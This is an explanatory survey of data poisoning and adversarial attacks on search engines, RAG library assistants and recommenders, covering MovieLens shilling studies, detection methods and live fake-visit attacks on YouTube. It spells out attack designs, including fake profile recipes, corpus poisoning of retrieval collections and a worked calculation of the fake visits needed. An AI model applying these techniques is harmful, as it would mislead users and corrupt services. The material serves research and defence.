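# Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning in Search and Recommendation Systems

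## How search and recommendation systems learn, and where false data enters

Search engines and recommender systems select the few items a person sees from among millions. A search engine ranks documents by how well they match a query, while a recommender system usually chooses items based on records of what people rated, clicked or borrowed. Both rely on material that outsiders supply, such as web pages, articles, reviews, ratings and clicks. An attacker can therefore feed the system false material without breaking into it, either to make people see a product or claim more often (a promotion attack) or to make them see a rival's less often (a demotion attack).

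Site owners have adjusted their pages to rank higher for about as long as web search has existed, some within the search engines' rules and some by tricks such as stuffing a page with keywords. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a November 2025 survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, notes that keyword stuffing is now fairly easy to catch. The neural networks since added to search introduced a new weakness, because changes of wording that a human reader would overlook can raise a document's rank. Recommendation systems have a similar history of manipulation through fake profiles, which are invented user accounts whose ratings or clicks influence what other people see. Older papers call this "shilling". Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such attacks and the defences against them.

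### One query through a library system

A university library's search page contains most of the relevant components. If a student asks whether fasting lowers blood pressure, the library sends the question to an index, a searchable store of records that covers far more than the library's own collection. Many academic libraries use the Central Discovery Index from Ex Libris, a library-software firm owned by Clarivate. Clarivate (2024) reported that the index held over 5 billion records from thousands of publishers, aggregators and repositories.

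Ex Libris also sells Primo Research Assistant, an AI tool that uses that index. According to Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) first turns the student's question into a Boolean query made of several rewordings joined by OR. If the question is in Spanish, some rewordings are in Spanish and the rest are in English. The index then returns records by plain keyword matching, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) Library. Software then re-ranks up to 30 of the top results by their embeddings and keeps five. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, image, user or item, so that similar things lie close together. For example, a paper on "time-restricted eating" and a question about fasting should have embeddings that are close together, even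 though they share few words.

Other search systems use embeddings from the start. A dense retriever stores an embedding for every document in advance, computes one for the query when it arrives, and fetches the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A neural ranker, a neural network that scores how well a document answers a query, then puts the retrieved documents in order. The retriever usually processes the query and documents separately, which is fast enough for millions of documents. The ranker usually processes the query and each document together, which is slower but more accurate.

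An attacker has to get past both steps, because a planted document that the first step fails to fetch never reaches the ranker. In the Primo design, the document would need the right keywords, then a place among the top 30, then a place among the final five. Most studies test attacks on one stage at a time, and Liu and colleagues list attacks on the whole pipeline as an open problem. A success rate measured on a ranker alone therefore probably overstates how often the same attack would succeed in a working system.

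San José State University (SJSU) Library's *How It Works* explains that, to write the summary, the system combines the retrieved abstracts and metadata with the student's question and sends them to an OpenAI model, which returns an answer with references. Using a language model to write an answer from documents fetched by a search step is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Because the model works from abstracts and metadata, a false abstract could be enough to make its answer wrong. The student may also be less likely to notice the error. Kong's April 2026 opinion piece, *When Search Starts Answering*, argues that a smooth summary hides which materials the system included and how it ranked them, choices that a reader could at least partly inspect in a plain list of results.

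Alongside all this, the catalogue may show a "readers also borrowed" list. It rests on collaborative filtering, which means recommending items by finding patterns in many users' ratings or behaviour. The simplest version counts pairs: if many people who borrowed one book also borrowed another, each appears beside the other. The University of Huddersfield's *Circulation and Recommendation Data* is a public example of the loan data behind such a list. Larger recommenders learn an embedding for every user and item. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the training step as

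Θ* = arg min L_rec(f_θ(D)),

where D is the stored data (clicks, likes, and sometimes text and images), f_θ is the recommender, and L_rec measures how badly its predictions fit. Training searches for the settings Θ* that make the misfit smallest. Whoever can add to D has some influence over Θ*.

### Poisoned data, planted documents and altered inputs

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data to change a model's later output. In the library, a group of cardholders could keep borrowing an obscure diet book together with the standard nutrition textbooks. The next time the library recomputes its lists, the diet book might appear beside the textbooks. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's task as one optimisation nested inside another. The attacker looks for the false data D_M that will best serve the attack once the system has trained on D and D_M together. The attacker therefore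 has to estimate how each candidate D_M would affect the trained system, usually by training a stand-in model.

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to the collection so that searches retrieve them, which works without retraining the model. For example, someone might upload an invented study to an open repository, with an abstract that closely matches questions about fasting and blood pressure. Once the repository is indexed, the assistant can retrieve the study and summarise it.

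An adversarial example is an input changed, often slightly, so that an already trained model misjudges it. For example, a publisher might replace a few words with near-synonyms in a genuine article's abstract, causing a neural ranker to move the article from the fourth page of results to the first even though the research is the same.

These terms overlap in the literature. Liu and colleagues classify corpus poisoning as an adversarial attack on retrieval, because researchers often craft the planted text with the same techniques. A planted document can also become training data if the operator later trains on the collection. A practical way to tell the two apart is by what would undo the damage. If an operator deletes a planted document from the index or restores an altered abstract, the next search will be clean. Deleting false loans helps only after the operator also recomputes the recommender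 without them.

The current reference taxonomy is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication AI 100-2, which sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places data poisoning at the training stage and adversarial examples, under "evasion", at the deployment stage. Its index has no entry for corpus poisoning. The closest term is "knowledge base poisoning" of RAG systems, which it lists as a technique of indirect prompt injection. That category does not fit corpus poisoning well, because prompt injection is text in a document or link that a language model treats as an instruction. An invented study need not contain any instruction, and a library that shows only a ranked list has no language model to inject. NIST's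 term "resource control" fits better, since it describes an attacker's ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in at runtime.

The taxonomy also separates attacks by goal, distinguishing integrity violations, which push one chosen item up or down, from availability breakdowns, which make the whole service worse. Availability breakdowns are easier to spot because they show up in routine performance figures. *Spattack* (2025), a paper on recommenders that train across many users' devices, notes that targeted attacks tend to be stealthier and more harmful in practice.

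A recommender that retrains on fresh clicks gives outsiders some influence over its training. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but this difficulty applies less to such recommenders. The real cases they list include Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and Google's Gmail spam filter, both of which, like these recommenders, updated continuously on data from outsiders.

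### What an attacker knows and controls

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its training data and parameters. Few outsiders have this knowledge, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn the most damage an attacker could do. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its training data.

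In a well-known method, black-box attackers, who cannot see the target model's internals, query it many times, train a surrogate model to imitate its answers, develop a white-box attack on the surrogate, and then try that attack on the real system. Liu and colleagues note that search is unusually exposed to this method because each query returns an entire ranked list to imitate. Usage limits make the method harder to carry out. Ex Libris caps daily searches on its assistant as an "internal preventative measure", and although the company does not say what the cap is meant to prevent, it would slow anyone who needed thousands of queries.

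Recommender researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. *Spattack* argues that many published attacks assume access to all or a large part of the interaction history, while the data in deployed systems is usually sparse, scattered or protected for privacy. That criticism seems right for commercial platforms, but it does not apply everywhere. The University of Huddersfield, for example, put the data behind its suggestions online for anyone to download.

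What an attacker controls is separate from what the attacker knows. An attacker may control accounts, and through them ratings or loans. They may also control clicks, which may not require an account, or documents, or images such as book covers and product photographs. An altered cover is poisoned data if the recommender learns from it, and an adversarial example if a finished model only scores it. Each false account costs money and risks discovery, so *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) models an attacker who adds a limited number of profiles, each interacting with only a few items. This attacker also reads titles, descriptions and images from public product pages.

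### How open each channel is

Loan records are probably the hardest of these channels to corrupt at scale, because each false loan requires a registered borrower's library card. Some products limit attacks further. The one described in Axiell's *Recommendations engines let your users reading habits do the talking* draws on loans at the reader's own library and shows only titles in stock there, so an outsider could not use it to promote a book that the library does not hold. But a small library may have only a handful of loans for a title, so a few false ones could distort its recommendations.

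Some recommendation systems learn from anonymous clicks. In *Implementing Recommendations in the PATHS System*, Clough, Otegi and colleagues used pairs of items that visitors had viewed to build "people who viewed this item also viewed" lists for Europeana, the portal to Europe's digitised heritage collections. Only 10.3% of the items had enough data for any recommendation, and visitors had viewed only 4.3% of the item pairs more than once. These figures are not evidence of manipulation, but where most pairs rest on a single visit, a few fake visits could plausibly outweigh the real ones.

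Casual visitors cannot write directly to a vendor's curated index, but its security depends on the thousands of sources that feed it. The index is about as selective as the least careful repository or publisher the vendor accepts, and with 5 billion records, nobody reads the entries one by one.

A crawl of the open web has almost no barriers to entry. Anyone can publish a page, and an attacker can also take over an address already in the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe the second method for training sets distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of the listed domains come up for sale, and a buyer can replace the original content.

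### Measuring an attack

Top-k exposure asks how many people would see the promoted item. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* defines it as

h(t) = (genuine users with item t in their top-k list after the attack) ÷ (all genuine users counted),

and counts only users who have not already interacted with t. Say 2,000 readers have never borrowed the diet book, and after the attack it appears in the top ten for 60 of them. Exposure is 3%. The number means little without a baseline, because if 50 readers would have seen the book anyway, the attack gained half a percentage point.

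Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated goal, which varies widely. In much of the search literature, according to Liu and colleagues, an attempt succeeds if the target document rises at all. Moving from 90th place to 80th counts, though hardly any user would notice. A stricter measure, the boosted top-K rate, counts only documents that climb into the first K results.

Loss of ordinary accuracy measures the damage to everyone else. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) computes it as 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy before). If the system placed an item the user wanted in the top ten 20% of the time before the attack and 15% during it, the loss is 25%. The paper applies the same formula to NDCG, a score that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. In papers, "hit ratio" can mean either the top-ten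 accuracy score or top-k exposure, but a high value is good for accuracy and bad for exposure. Defences can lower ordinary accuracy too, so careful studies also report performance on clean data.

None of these metrics measures harm, since a student may see a planted title and ignore it. Most of the search figures also come from offline experiments on public datasets, where the number of planted documents is generally up to 10% of the number of originals. In an index of 5 billion records, 10% would be 500 million.

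### The basic defences

Adversarial training means training a model on manipulated examples so that it resists similar ones. It usually costs some accuracy on ordinary data.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter a result. For example, it can guarantee that replacing up to a given number of words in a document cannot move it into the top ten.

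The goal of detection is to find and remove fake accounts or doctored text before they do damage. Liu and colleagues report that a classifier recognised manipulated documents with up to 99.5% accuracy when trained on the same kinds of attack, but did poorly on other kinds.

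## Fake rating profiles in the MovieLens film recommender

Collaborative filtering relies on other people's ratings, some of which will always be careless or false. In *Promoting Recommendations*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) argued that researchers had compared algorithms on accuracy but neglected robustness, the ability to predict well from noisy data. They wanted designers to assume that some of the noise would come from attackers.

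A longer analysis by O'Mahony and colleagues (2004), *Collaborative Recommendation*, split robustness into accuracy and stability. Accuracy concerns predictions across the whole system, while stability concerns how far an attack moves the predictions for the items it targets. An attacker can shift the predictions for one film while the system stays accurate overall.

In these first attacks, the fake profiles matched real users' profiles except for a biased rating of the target item. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues call this a "perfect knowledge" attack and doubt that a real attacker could match the data so closely. The attack shows that the weakness exists, but gives little evidence of what an outsider could do.

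Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested an attacker who knows much less and can find out average ratings but cannot see any individual's ratings. They worked at GroupLens Research, the University of Minnesota group that runs MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on its users' ratings. Their dataset contained 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users, on a scale of 1 to 5. They ran the experiments offline, so the results show changes in predictions and recommendation lists, not effects on real users.

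### Two ways to predict a rating

Lam and Riedl attacked two common algorithms. The first, user-user collaborative filtering, finds people whose tastes resemble the user's and asks what they thought of the film:

p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v) · (r(v,i) − r̄(v)) ÷ Σ |w(u,v)|

Here p(u,i) is the predicted rating of film i for user u, r̄(u) is the user's average rating, and r(v,i) is the rating a neighbour v gave the film. The weight w(u,v) measures how closely the two users' ratings rise and fall together. The sums run over the 20 most similar users who have rated the film. Subtracting each neighbour's average, r̄(v), corrects for users who rate everything generously.

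Suppose a user's average rating is 3.5. Two real neighbours, each with a weight of 0.5, rated the film one point below their own averages. The weighted sum is −1.0 and the weights add up to 1.0, so the prediction is 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, and the film will not be recommended. An attacker then adds three fake neighbours, each with a weight of 0.6. They rate the film 1.4 points above their averages, for example by giving it a 5 when their average is 3.6. The sum becomes −1.0 + 3 × 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.52, the weights add up to 2.8, and the prediction rises to 3.5 + 1.52 ÷ 2.8, or about 4.04.

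The second algorithm, item-item collaborative filtering, compares films instead of people. It looks at how the user rated films similar to the one in question:

p(u,i) = Σ s(i,j) · r(u,j) ÷ Σ |s(i,j)|

The similarity s(i,j) is high if people tend to rate films i and j alike, and the sums run over the 20 most similar films that the user has rated. If the user gave a 2 to a film with similarity 0.6 and a 4 to a film with similarity 0.3, the prediction is (1.2 + 1.2) ÷ 0.9, or about 2.7. If fake profiles raise the second similarity to 0.9, the prediction rises to 3.2.

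An attacker has less control over the item-item prediction. Fake profiles can change the similarities between films, but the prediction is a weighted average of the user's own ratings, so it can never exceed the highest of them. The user-user formula has no such limit, because it starts from the user's average rating and adds a weighted average of how far the neighbours rated the film above or below their own averages.

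### Random and average profiles

Lam and Riedl built two kinds of fake profile. In a random profile, the ratings for non-target films are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 3.6, the average of all ratings in the dataset, with a standard deviation of 1.1. An average profile uses the same spread but centres each rating on that film's average. MovieLens displayed these averages, and the Internet Movie Database published similar ones. Both kinds of profile give the target films a 5 to promote them or a 1 to demote them.

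Average profiles work better than random ones because real users partly agree about which films are good, so a profile of average ratings resembles many people a little. Random profiles resemble people only by chance. The user-user algorithm ignored profiles whose similarity to the user was below 0.1, which probably excluded many random ones.

Every fake profile rated every film. Both algorithms reduce the similarity between users or films that have few ratings in common, which is why earlier attacks with short profiles had done poorly.

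The 24 experiments covered every combination of two algorithms, two kinds of profile, two goals (promotion and demotion) and three attack sizes (25, 50 or 100 fake profiles). All used the same 22 target films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each.

### Results with 100 fake profiles

Earlier studies had mostly measured how far predictions moved. Lam and Riedl thought this could mislead, since raising a prediction from 2 to 3 rarely gets a film recommended, while raising it from 4 to 5 often does. So they also counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40, counting ties as fractions. They chose 40 because the median search in the logs of 137,991 MovieLens recommendation searches ended within the first 40 films.

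| Algorithm | Goal | Fake profiles | Change in predicted rating | Change in top-40 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | Promote | Random | +0.83 | +1,649% |
| User-user | Promote | Average | +1.30 | +1,918% |
| User-user | Demote | Random | −0.76 | −32% |
| User-user | Demote | Average | −0.96 | −75% |
| Item-item | Promote | Random | +0.07 | +229% |
| Item-item | Promote | Average | +0.47 | +117% |
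| Item-item | Demote | Random | +0.09 | +333% |
| Item-item | Demote | Average | −0.36 | −71% |

Before the attack, an average of 0.57 target films appeared in each user's top 40 under the user-user algorithm. The attack raised that by 1,918%, to about 11.5, so target films filled more than a quarter of the list. Under the item-item algorithm, the same attack raised the average only from 0.24 to about 0.52, so most users would still have seen at most one target film.

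The item-item results are also erratic. Random profiles meant to demote the films made them appear more than four times as often. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, but in small examples they found that an attack that worked on one user sometimes had the opposite effect on others. Adding 25 average profiles increased top-40 appearances by 158%, but adding 100 increased them by only 117%, even though the predicted ratings kept rising.

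One reviewer suspected that the user-user algorithm did badly only because it used 20 neighbours, which a hundred fake profiles could easily displace. Lam and Riedl repeated some experiments with 500 neighbours. The results changed very little, and overall the algorithm was slightly easier to attack with the larger neighbourhood.

The choice of target films probably matters more. Fourteen of the 22 had 116 ratings or fewer, and under user-user such films gained the most from promotion. Popularity explained about 87% of the variation in how much the attack with 100 average profiles helped each film. A film with seven real ratings can offer a user at most seven real neighbours, so the fakes face little competition. Because the nineteen-fold increase is an average over a set with many obscure titles, it is a weaker guide to what an attacker could do for a film that thousands of people have rated.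 But new releases also start with few ratings, and they are the films a distributor would most want to promote.

Lam and Riedl recommended the item-item algorithm and suggested that operators get the first ratings of new films from critics or trusted volunteers. In a follow-up paper, *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems*, they warned that protecting privacy could make attacks easier. A service that keeps as little data as possible about each user may have so few ratings per item that every item becomes an easy target. Libraries that delete old loan records to protect their readers could face the same problem.

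### Would the operator notice?

Operators often monitor mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. It rose by no more than 0.023 of a point in any of the 24 experiments. The 22 target films accounted for about 1% of all ratings, so even large errors on them would hardly affect the overall figure. Users would be unlikely to notice such a small increase either, since MovieLens displayed predictions in half-point steps.

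An operator who watched only this figure would probably have missed most of the attacks. Lam and Riedl were more cautious and thought the evidence was insufficient to decide either way, because researchers comparing two algorithms sometimes treat differences this small as significant.

Simply counting the ratings in each profile would have caught every fake, since each fake had rated all 3,404 films and the average real user had rated about 134. Lam and Riedl acknowledged this and expected real attacks to be subtler.

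The experiments show that a small number of accounts can take over a recommender if each is allowed to submit thousands of ratings. A hundred fake accounts made up only 1.3% of users but supplied 340,400 ratings, about a quarter of all the ratings in the system after the attack. Even the smallest attack, with 25 accounts, contributed nearly 8%. A limit on ratings per account would have ruled out these attacks.

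Later experiments tested much shorter profiles on a public MovieLens dataset of 100,000 ratings by 943 users. They added fake profiles equal to 2% of the users, or about 19 accounts, with 100 ratings each, which made up under 2% of all ratings. The promoted film reached the top ten for only 3% of users with average profiles, but for 65% with profiles tailored to the user-user formula. So a small number of accounts with a modest number of ratings can succeed, at least on a small dataset, but the attacker needs to know how the algorithm works and roughly which films people like.

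Researchers disagree about how hard that knowledge is to get. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings. In other tests, attackers could use only what they collected by crawling a recommendation service. They reconstructed up to 65% of users' neighbourhoods on a mid-sized dataset and up to 90% on a small one, but still could not mount a successful attack in practice.

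There is little evidence about fake profiles from MovieLens itself. A long-term user was convinced that people were faking ratings for new films, which partly prompted Lam and Riedl's 2004 study. They searched the site's data and found no sign of it. To show the potential harm, they cite an earlier experiment in which Cosley, Lam and colleagues showed people altered predictions. People tended to shift their own ratings towards the predictions, whether or not these were accurate. It is unclear whether their opinions changed or only their answers, but either way a successful attack could lead real users to add misleading ratings.

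### Bandwagon and segment attacks

The average attack requires the attacker to look up the average ratings of many films. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues at DePaul University, 2005) describes a simpler alternative, the bandwagon attack, in which each fake profile gives top marks to the target and a few blockbusters. Because so many people have rated the blockbusters, the fake profile shares rated films with almost every user. Against the user-user algorithm, this attack did nearly as well as the average attack, and the attacker needs only a bestseller list to prepare it.

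Neither attack was very effective against the item-item algorithm. In tests on the 100,000-rating dataset, average profiles put the promoted film on the recommendation lists of no more than about 3% of users, even when the lists held 50 films. At that point, switching to item-item looked like a good defence.

The segment attack weakened that conclusion. It aims at a group with known tastes, such as horror fans, instead of all users. The fake profiles give top ratings to the target film and to films the group already likes, and low ratings to other films. In the item-item formula, this raises the similarity between the target film and the group's favourites, so the fans' own high ratings of those favourites raise the target's predicted rating.

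Mobasher and colleagues chose five horror films (*Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*) and tested the attack on people who had rated at least three of them 4 or 5. Adding fake profiles equal to 1% of users put the promoted film on these people's recommendation lists far more often than the average attack had. The effect across all users was much weaker. The attack also worked, though less strongly, on people who liked only two of the five films. The researchers confirmed the result with a second group based on Harrison Ford films.

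The attack's narrow reach may be an advantage for an attacker with something to sell. A horror producer gains little from having a film recommended to people who dislike horror, and those people might complain. The narrow reach also makes the damage harder to see in figures averaged over all users. Item-item is still the safer of the two algorithms, but mainly against attacks aimed at all users.

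An attack that is good at demoting films can be bad at promoting them. In later tests on the same dataset, one of the crudest attacks was the most effective at demoting films under the user-user algorithm. Each fake profile gave the target film the lowest rating and a random selection of other films the highest. This shifted predictions almost twice as much as the average attack did, but when the ratings were reversed to promote a film, the attack did worse than even random profiles. Low ratings are rare on MovieLens, so a few extra ones can have a large effect.

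### Detecting fake profiles

The DePaul group next tried to detect the fake profiles. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, observes that effective attacks follow recognisable patterns because attackers design them around the algorithm's formula. The group turned these patterns into measurable features of a profile. General features include how far its ratings depart from each film's average, how closely it resembles its nearest neighbours, and how many films it covers. Other features are specific to one type of attack. For example, a large gap between a profile's ratings of the suspected target and its ratings of other films suggests a bandwagon attack.

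The group trained three kinds of classifier on these features, using profiles labelled as real or fake. In tests where average profiles equalled 1% of users, a decision tree and a support vector machine caught nearly all the fakes but flagged more real users than a nearest-neighbour classifier did. The support vector machine did best overall. Once the system had removed the profiles it flagged, attacks smaller than 10% of the user base no longer moved the target's predicted rating.

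Because real users vastly outnumber fake ones, even a low false-alarm rate can flag more real users than fakes. On a site with 943 real users and nine fakes, a detector that catches every fake and wrongly flags 5% of real users would flag about 47 real people along with the nine fakes. In the DePaul tests, removing the flagged profiles raised the mean absolute error by less than 0.05. That is small, but it could be about twice the largest increase that Lam and Riedl's attacks caused, although the datasets differ. The filter protects the targeted films but may make predictions slightly worse overall.

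Williams notes that people with unusual tastes are most at risk of a false alarm. Collaborative filtering can match such people with others like them, so removing their profiles defeats part of its purpose. Organised protest poses a related problem. In autumn 2008, many video game fans posted complaints about the copy-protection software in the game *Spore* on its product page. Their ratings probably distorted recommendations for a while, but they were apparently real customers with a real grievance, and it is doubtful that any automated method could reliably tell sincere ratings from protest.

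*Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (Mehta, 2007) criticized existing detectors for needing a lot of training data and for low precision, meaning that too many of the profiles they flagged were genuine. It proposed methods that need no labelled examples. One uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a table of data, and treats each user as a variable. Fake profiles built to one design largely repeat each other, unlike those of real people, so the analysis can pick out users who contribute almost no variation of their own.

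The method performed very well against average profiles equal in number to 10% of users, and against mixtures of random, average and bandwagon profiles. A companion method sorts users into overlapping taste groups and removes the most tightly packed one, but it picked the wrong group about 20% of the time.

But in the tests, both methods were given the exact number of fake profiles, which a real operator would not know. If an operator set that number to 100 and there were no fakes, either method would flag 100 real users.

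Another approach filters neighbours at prediction time. It splits them into two clusters and, if the clusters' average ratings of the film differ enough, discards the cluster whose ratings vary less. In tests on a system that nobody had attacked, the filter raised the mean absolute error by about 10%. This is a serious drawback, since most systems are presumably not under attack most of the time.

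Attackers can also adapt. Hurley and colleagues pointed out that Mehta's method works partly because the fake profiles choose films at random, while real viewers mostly watch popular ones. They designed a variant of the average attack that favours popular films, and the method failed to detect it. They then built statistical models of rating behaviour that detected the new attack too.

Williams had hoped that attackers who abandoned the most effective designs would need many more accounts to achieve the same result, and that the sudden bursts of ratings would make them easier to spot. But later research generally found that disguised attacks were much harder to detect and not much less effective. Researchers do not know how closely any of these designs resemble attacks on real services, because companies have been reluctant to disclose weaknesses in their systems.

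### Recommenders that resist fake ratings

Instead of removing fake profiles, a designer can limit their influence. Mehta and Nejdl (2009), in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, combined the two ideas. Their work, and much of what followed, concerns matrix factorisation, which approximates the whole table of ratings R as a product of two smaller tables:

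R ≈ GH

G holds the users' embeddings and H holds the films'. The predicted rating is the product of a user's embedding and a film's. Training usually minimises squared error, which gives extreme ratings a lot of weight, so a block of fake 5s can shift a film's embedding substantially.

Robust matrix factorisation reduces the influence of fake profiles. Mehta's version looks for suspicious users, then trains without their ratings. A real user flagged by mistake loses influence over other people's recommendations but can keep the account, so a false alarm is less serious than it would be if the system deleted accounts. Cheng and Hurley used trimmed least squares, which leaves out the worst-fitting ratings during training, so the system does not have to decide which users are fake.

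The tests of Mehta's version again depended on knowing the size of the attack. In one set, the researchers gave the system the exact number of fake profiles. In another, the system always discounted 7% of users, or about 66 in the 943-user dataset. If only nine of the accounts were fake, at least 57 real users would lose their influence.

Other designs resisted attacks by basing predictions on groups of users instead of individuals. One sorted users into 30 segments with similar tastes and compared each person with the segments' average ratings. Average attacks moved its predictions much less than the user-user algorithm's, and its mean absolute error on clean data was 0.75 or 0.76, depending on how it formed the segments, compared with 0.74 for the user-user algorithm. Researchers then designed more varied fake profiles that did not fall neatly into one segment. When fake profiles equalled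 5% of users, the varied ones increased the number of predictions of 4 or above by 40%, compared with about 10% for ordinary average profiles.

Sandvig and colleagues recommended films using rules such as "people who liked these two films also liked this one", and accepted a rule only if enough users supported it. In average attacks smaller than 15% of the user base, the attacked film reached 0.1% of users, compared with 80% to 100% under user-user collaborative filtering. But the system could recommend fewer films, because many did not appear in any rule with enough support. It also remained vulnerable to the segment attack, which creates the kind of association the rules capture.

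A few algorithms have mathematical guarantees about their robustness. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that nearest-neighbour methods like Lam and Riedl's can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while a class of "linear" algorithms is relatively robust. A linear algorithm's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions it would make from the real profiles alone and from the fake profiles alone. The weight on the real profiles grows as the user rates more items, so users who have rated only a few items get the least protection.

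Another algorithm, the influence limiter, gives each account a reputation that rises when its ratings help predict other people's and falls when they do not. Its designers proved a bound on the damage that a given number of fake accounts can do, whatever ratings they submit. It therefore relies less than the detectors do on guessing how an attacker constructs fake profiles, which helps against later attackers who computed them by optimisation instead of following a fixed recipe. Its accuracy on ordinary recommendations was less well established.

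## Fake visits on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn

The experiments on MovieLens ratings ran offline, and every fake profile needed its own account. Recommendations based on visits are easier to manipulate because many sites let people browse without logging in. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai used fake visits to attack five live services. Their script repeatedly opened two items' pages together so that the site would count the items as related and recommend one to people viewing the other.

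### How joint visits become recommendations

As on Europeana, "also viewed" lists are usually based on counts of joint visits, or co-visitations. On YouTube, a joint visit meant that someone watched one video after another in the same browser session. Yang and colleagues describe the stored counts as a co-visitation graph, a network in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that someone has visited together. Each point records the item's total visits, and each line records the number of joint visits.

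A very popular video shares viewers with almost everything, so raw counts would put the same few hits on every list. The system corrects for this by dividing:

s(i,j) = w(i,j) ÷ f(w(i), w(j))

Here s(i,j) is the similarity of items i and j, w(i,j) is their number of joint visits, and w(i) and w(j) are their separate totals. *The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) describes a method in which f is the product w(i) × w(j). Amazon's published method in effect uses the square root of that product. *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm* (2011), a blog post by a co-author of Amazon's method, describes YouTube's system as a variation on that method. The site ranks other items by their similarity to the one on the screen and shows the top few. In 2017, YouTube usually showed 20 items, eBay five and Amazon four.

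Suppose an anchor video, the one people are watching, has 5,000 views. The last video on its list, the rival, has 2,000 views and 40 joint visits with the anchor. An attacker wants to replace the rival with a target video that has 100 views and no joint visits with the anchor. Each fake joint visit adds one to the joint count and one to the views of both videos. The anchor's views affect the rival and the target equally, so it is enough to divide each video's joint visits by its own views:

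- Rival: 40 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0200
- Target after two fake joint visits: 2 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.0196
- Target after three: 3 ÷ 103 ≈ 0.0291

The attacker needs at least three fake visits to put the target above the rival. Under the square-root formula, the attacker would need ten, because that formula penalises the rival less for being popular.

YouTube left out videos with fewer views than a set minimum, which blocked the version of this attack that needs the fewest fake visits. If the minimum were 500, the target would need 400 more views, so getting onto this one list would take 400 visits instead of three. But the attacker could spread those 400 visits over 20 similar anchors, 20 for each. The target would then have 500 views and a score of 20 ÷ 500 = 0.04 with every anchor, twice the rival's. The minimum therefore deters someone who wants a place on one list more than someone who wants a place on many.

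### Choosing which pages to attack

Yang and colleagues measure an attack's gain as the chance that a random visit to the site lands on a page that now recommends the target. They estimate this chance by dividing the total past views of these pages, called anchors, by the views of all items. An attacker with a limited number of fake visits looks for the set of anchors that maximizes it. Popular anchors add more to the gain, but they usually require more fake visits because the videos already on their recommendation lists have more joint visits.

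Only an insider would know the whole graph and the minimum number of views. An outsider on YouTube could use the visible recommendation lists and view counts to work out an upper limit on the number of fake visits needed, then add visits gradually and stop once the target appeared. Sites such as eBay and Amazon showed only the lists, so the attacker also had to guess each item's popularity from clues such as its number of reviews, and correct the guesses by watching how soon the target appeared.

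Yang and colleagues compared these attackers in a simulation with 100,000 items and 5,000 fake joint visits. The attacker who saw only the lists gained almost a third as much exposure as the insider. This result depends on how well the attacker's clues indicate popularity, and the simulated review counts were strongly correlated with it (0.8).

Demotion is harder because an outsider cannot delete real joint visits and has to promote other items above the target until it drops off the list. Removing a video from eighth place on a nine-item list means promoting the ninth and tenth above it, and removing the top video means promoting nine others.

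### The live tests

The researchers spent about a week estimating data they could not see, then ran the attacks from a single server for three weeks. On each site they chose 40 items at random, 20 to promote and 20 to demote, and looked for anchors with similar keywords or in the same category. The software checked the recommendation lists every 12 hours and replaced anchors that were not responding. On YouTube it made about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 in total. The researchers disguised where the visits came from, so the results apply to an attacker who makes some effort to get past filters.

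On YouTube's live service, each promoted video entered the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchor videos on average. Both promotion and demotion worked on more than half of the anchors that the software chose. These figures don't measure harm to users. The anchors for each promoted video had over 600,000 past views in total, but that is weak evidence of how many people watched them after the attack. The researchers chose only anchors with 500 to 10,000 views because one server could not supply enough fake visits to attack the most popular videos.

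The researchers then tried to place a video among the personal recommendations of chosen users. They tested this on 25 accounts that they had created and given a viewing history. The attack needed only each account's public likes and channel subscriptions, and it reached more accounts as the number of fake visits grew.

The other four sites differed in ways that affected the results. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers set up ten fake accounts. Even with these accounts, they attacked fewer anchors than on YouTube and succeeded with a smaller share.

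Amazon showed a view-based list only for products with fewer than about five recent purchases. Products that sold more had a list based on what people bought together, which the researchers did not attack because each fake purchase would have cost money. They excluded products whose lists switched from one type to the other during the test, so the Amazon results cover only slow sellers. According to the IEEE Computer Society, Amazon's main item-to-item method starts from products a customer has bought or rated, so the attacked list was probably one of Amazon's less important ones.

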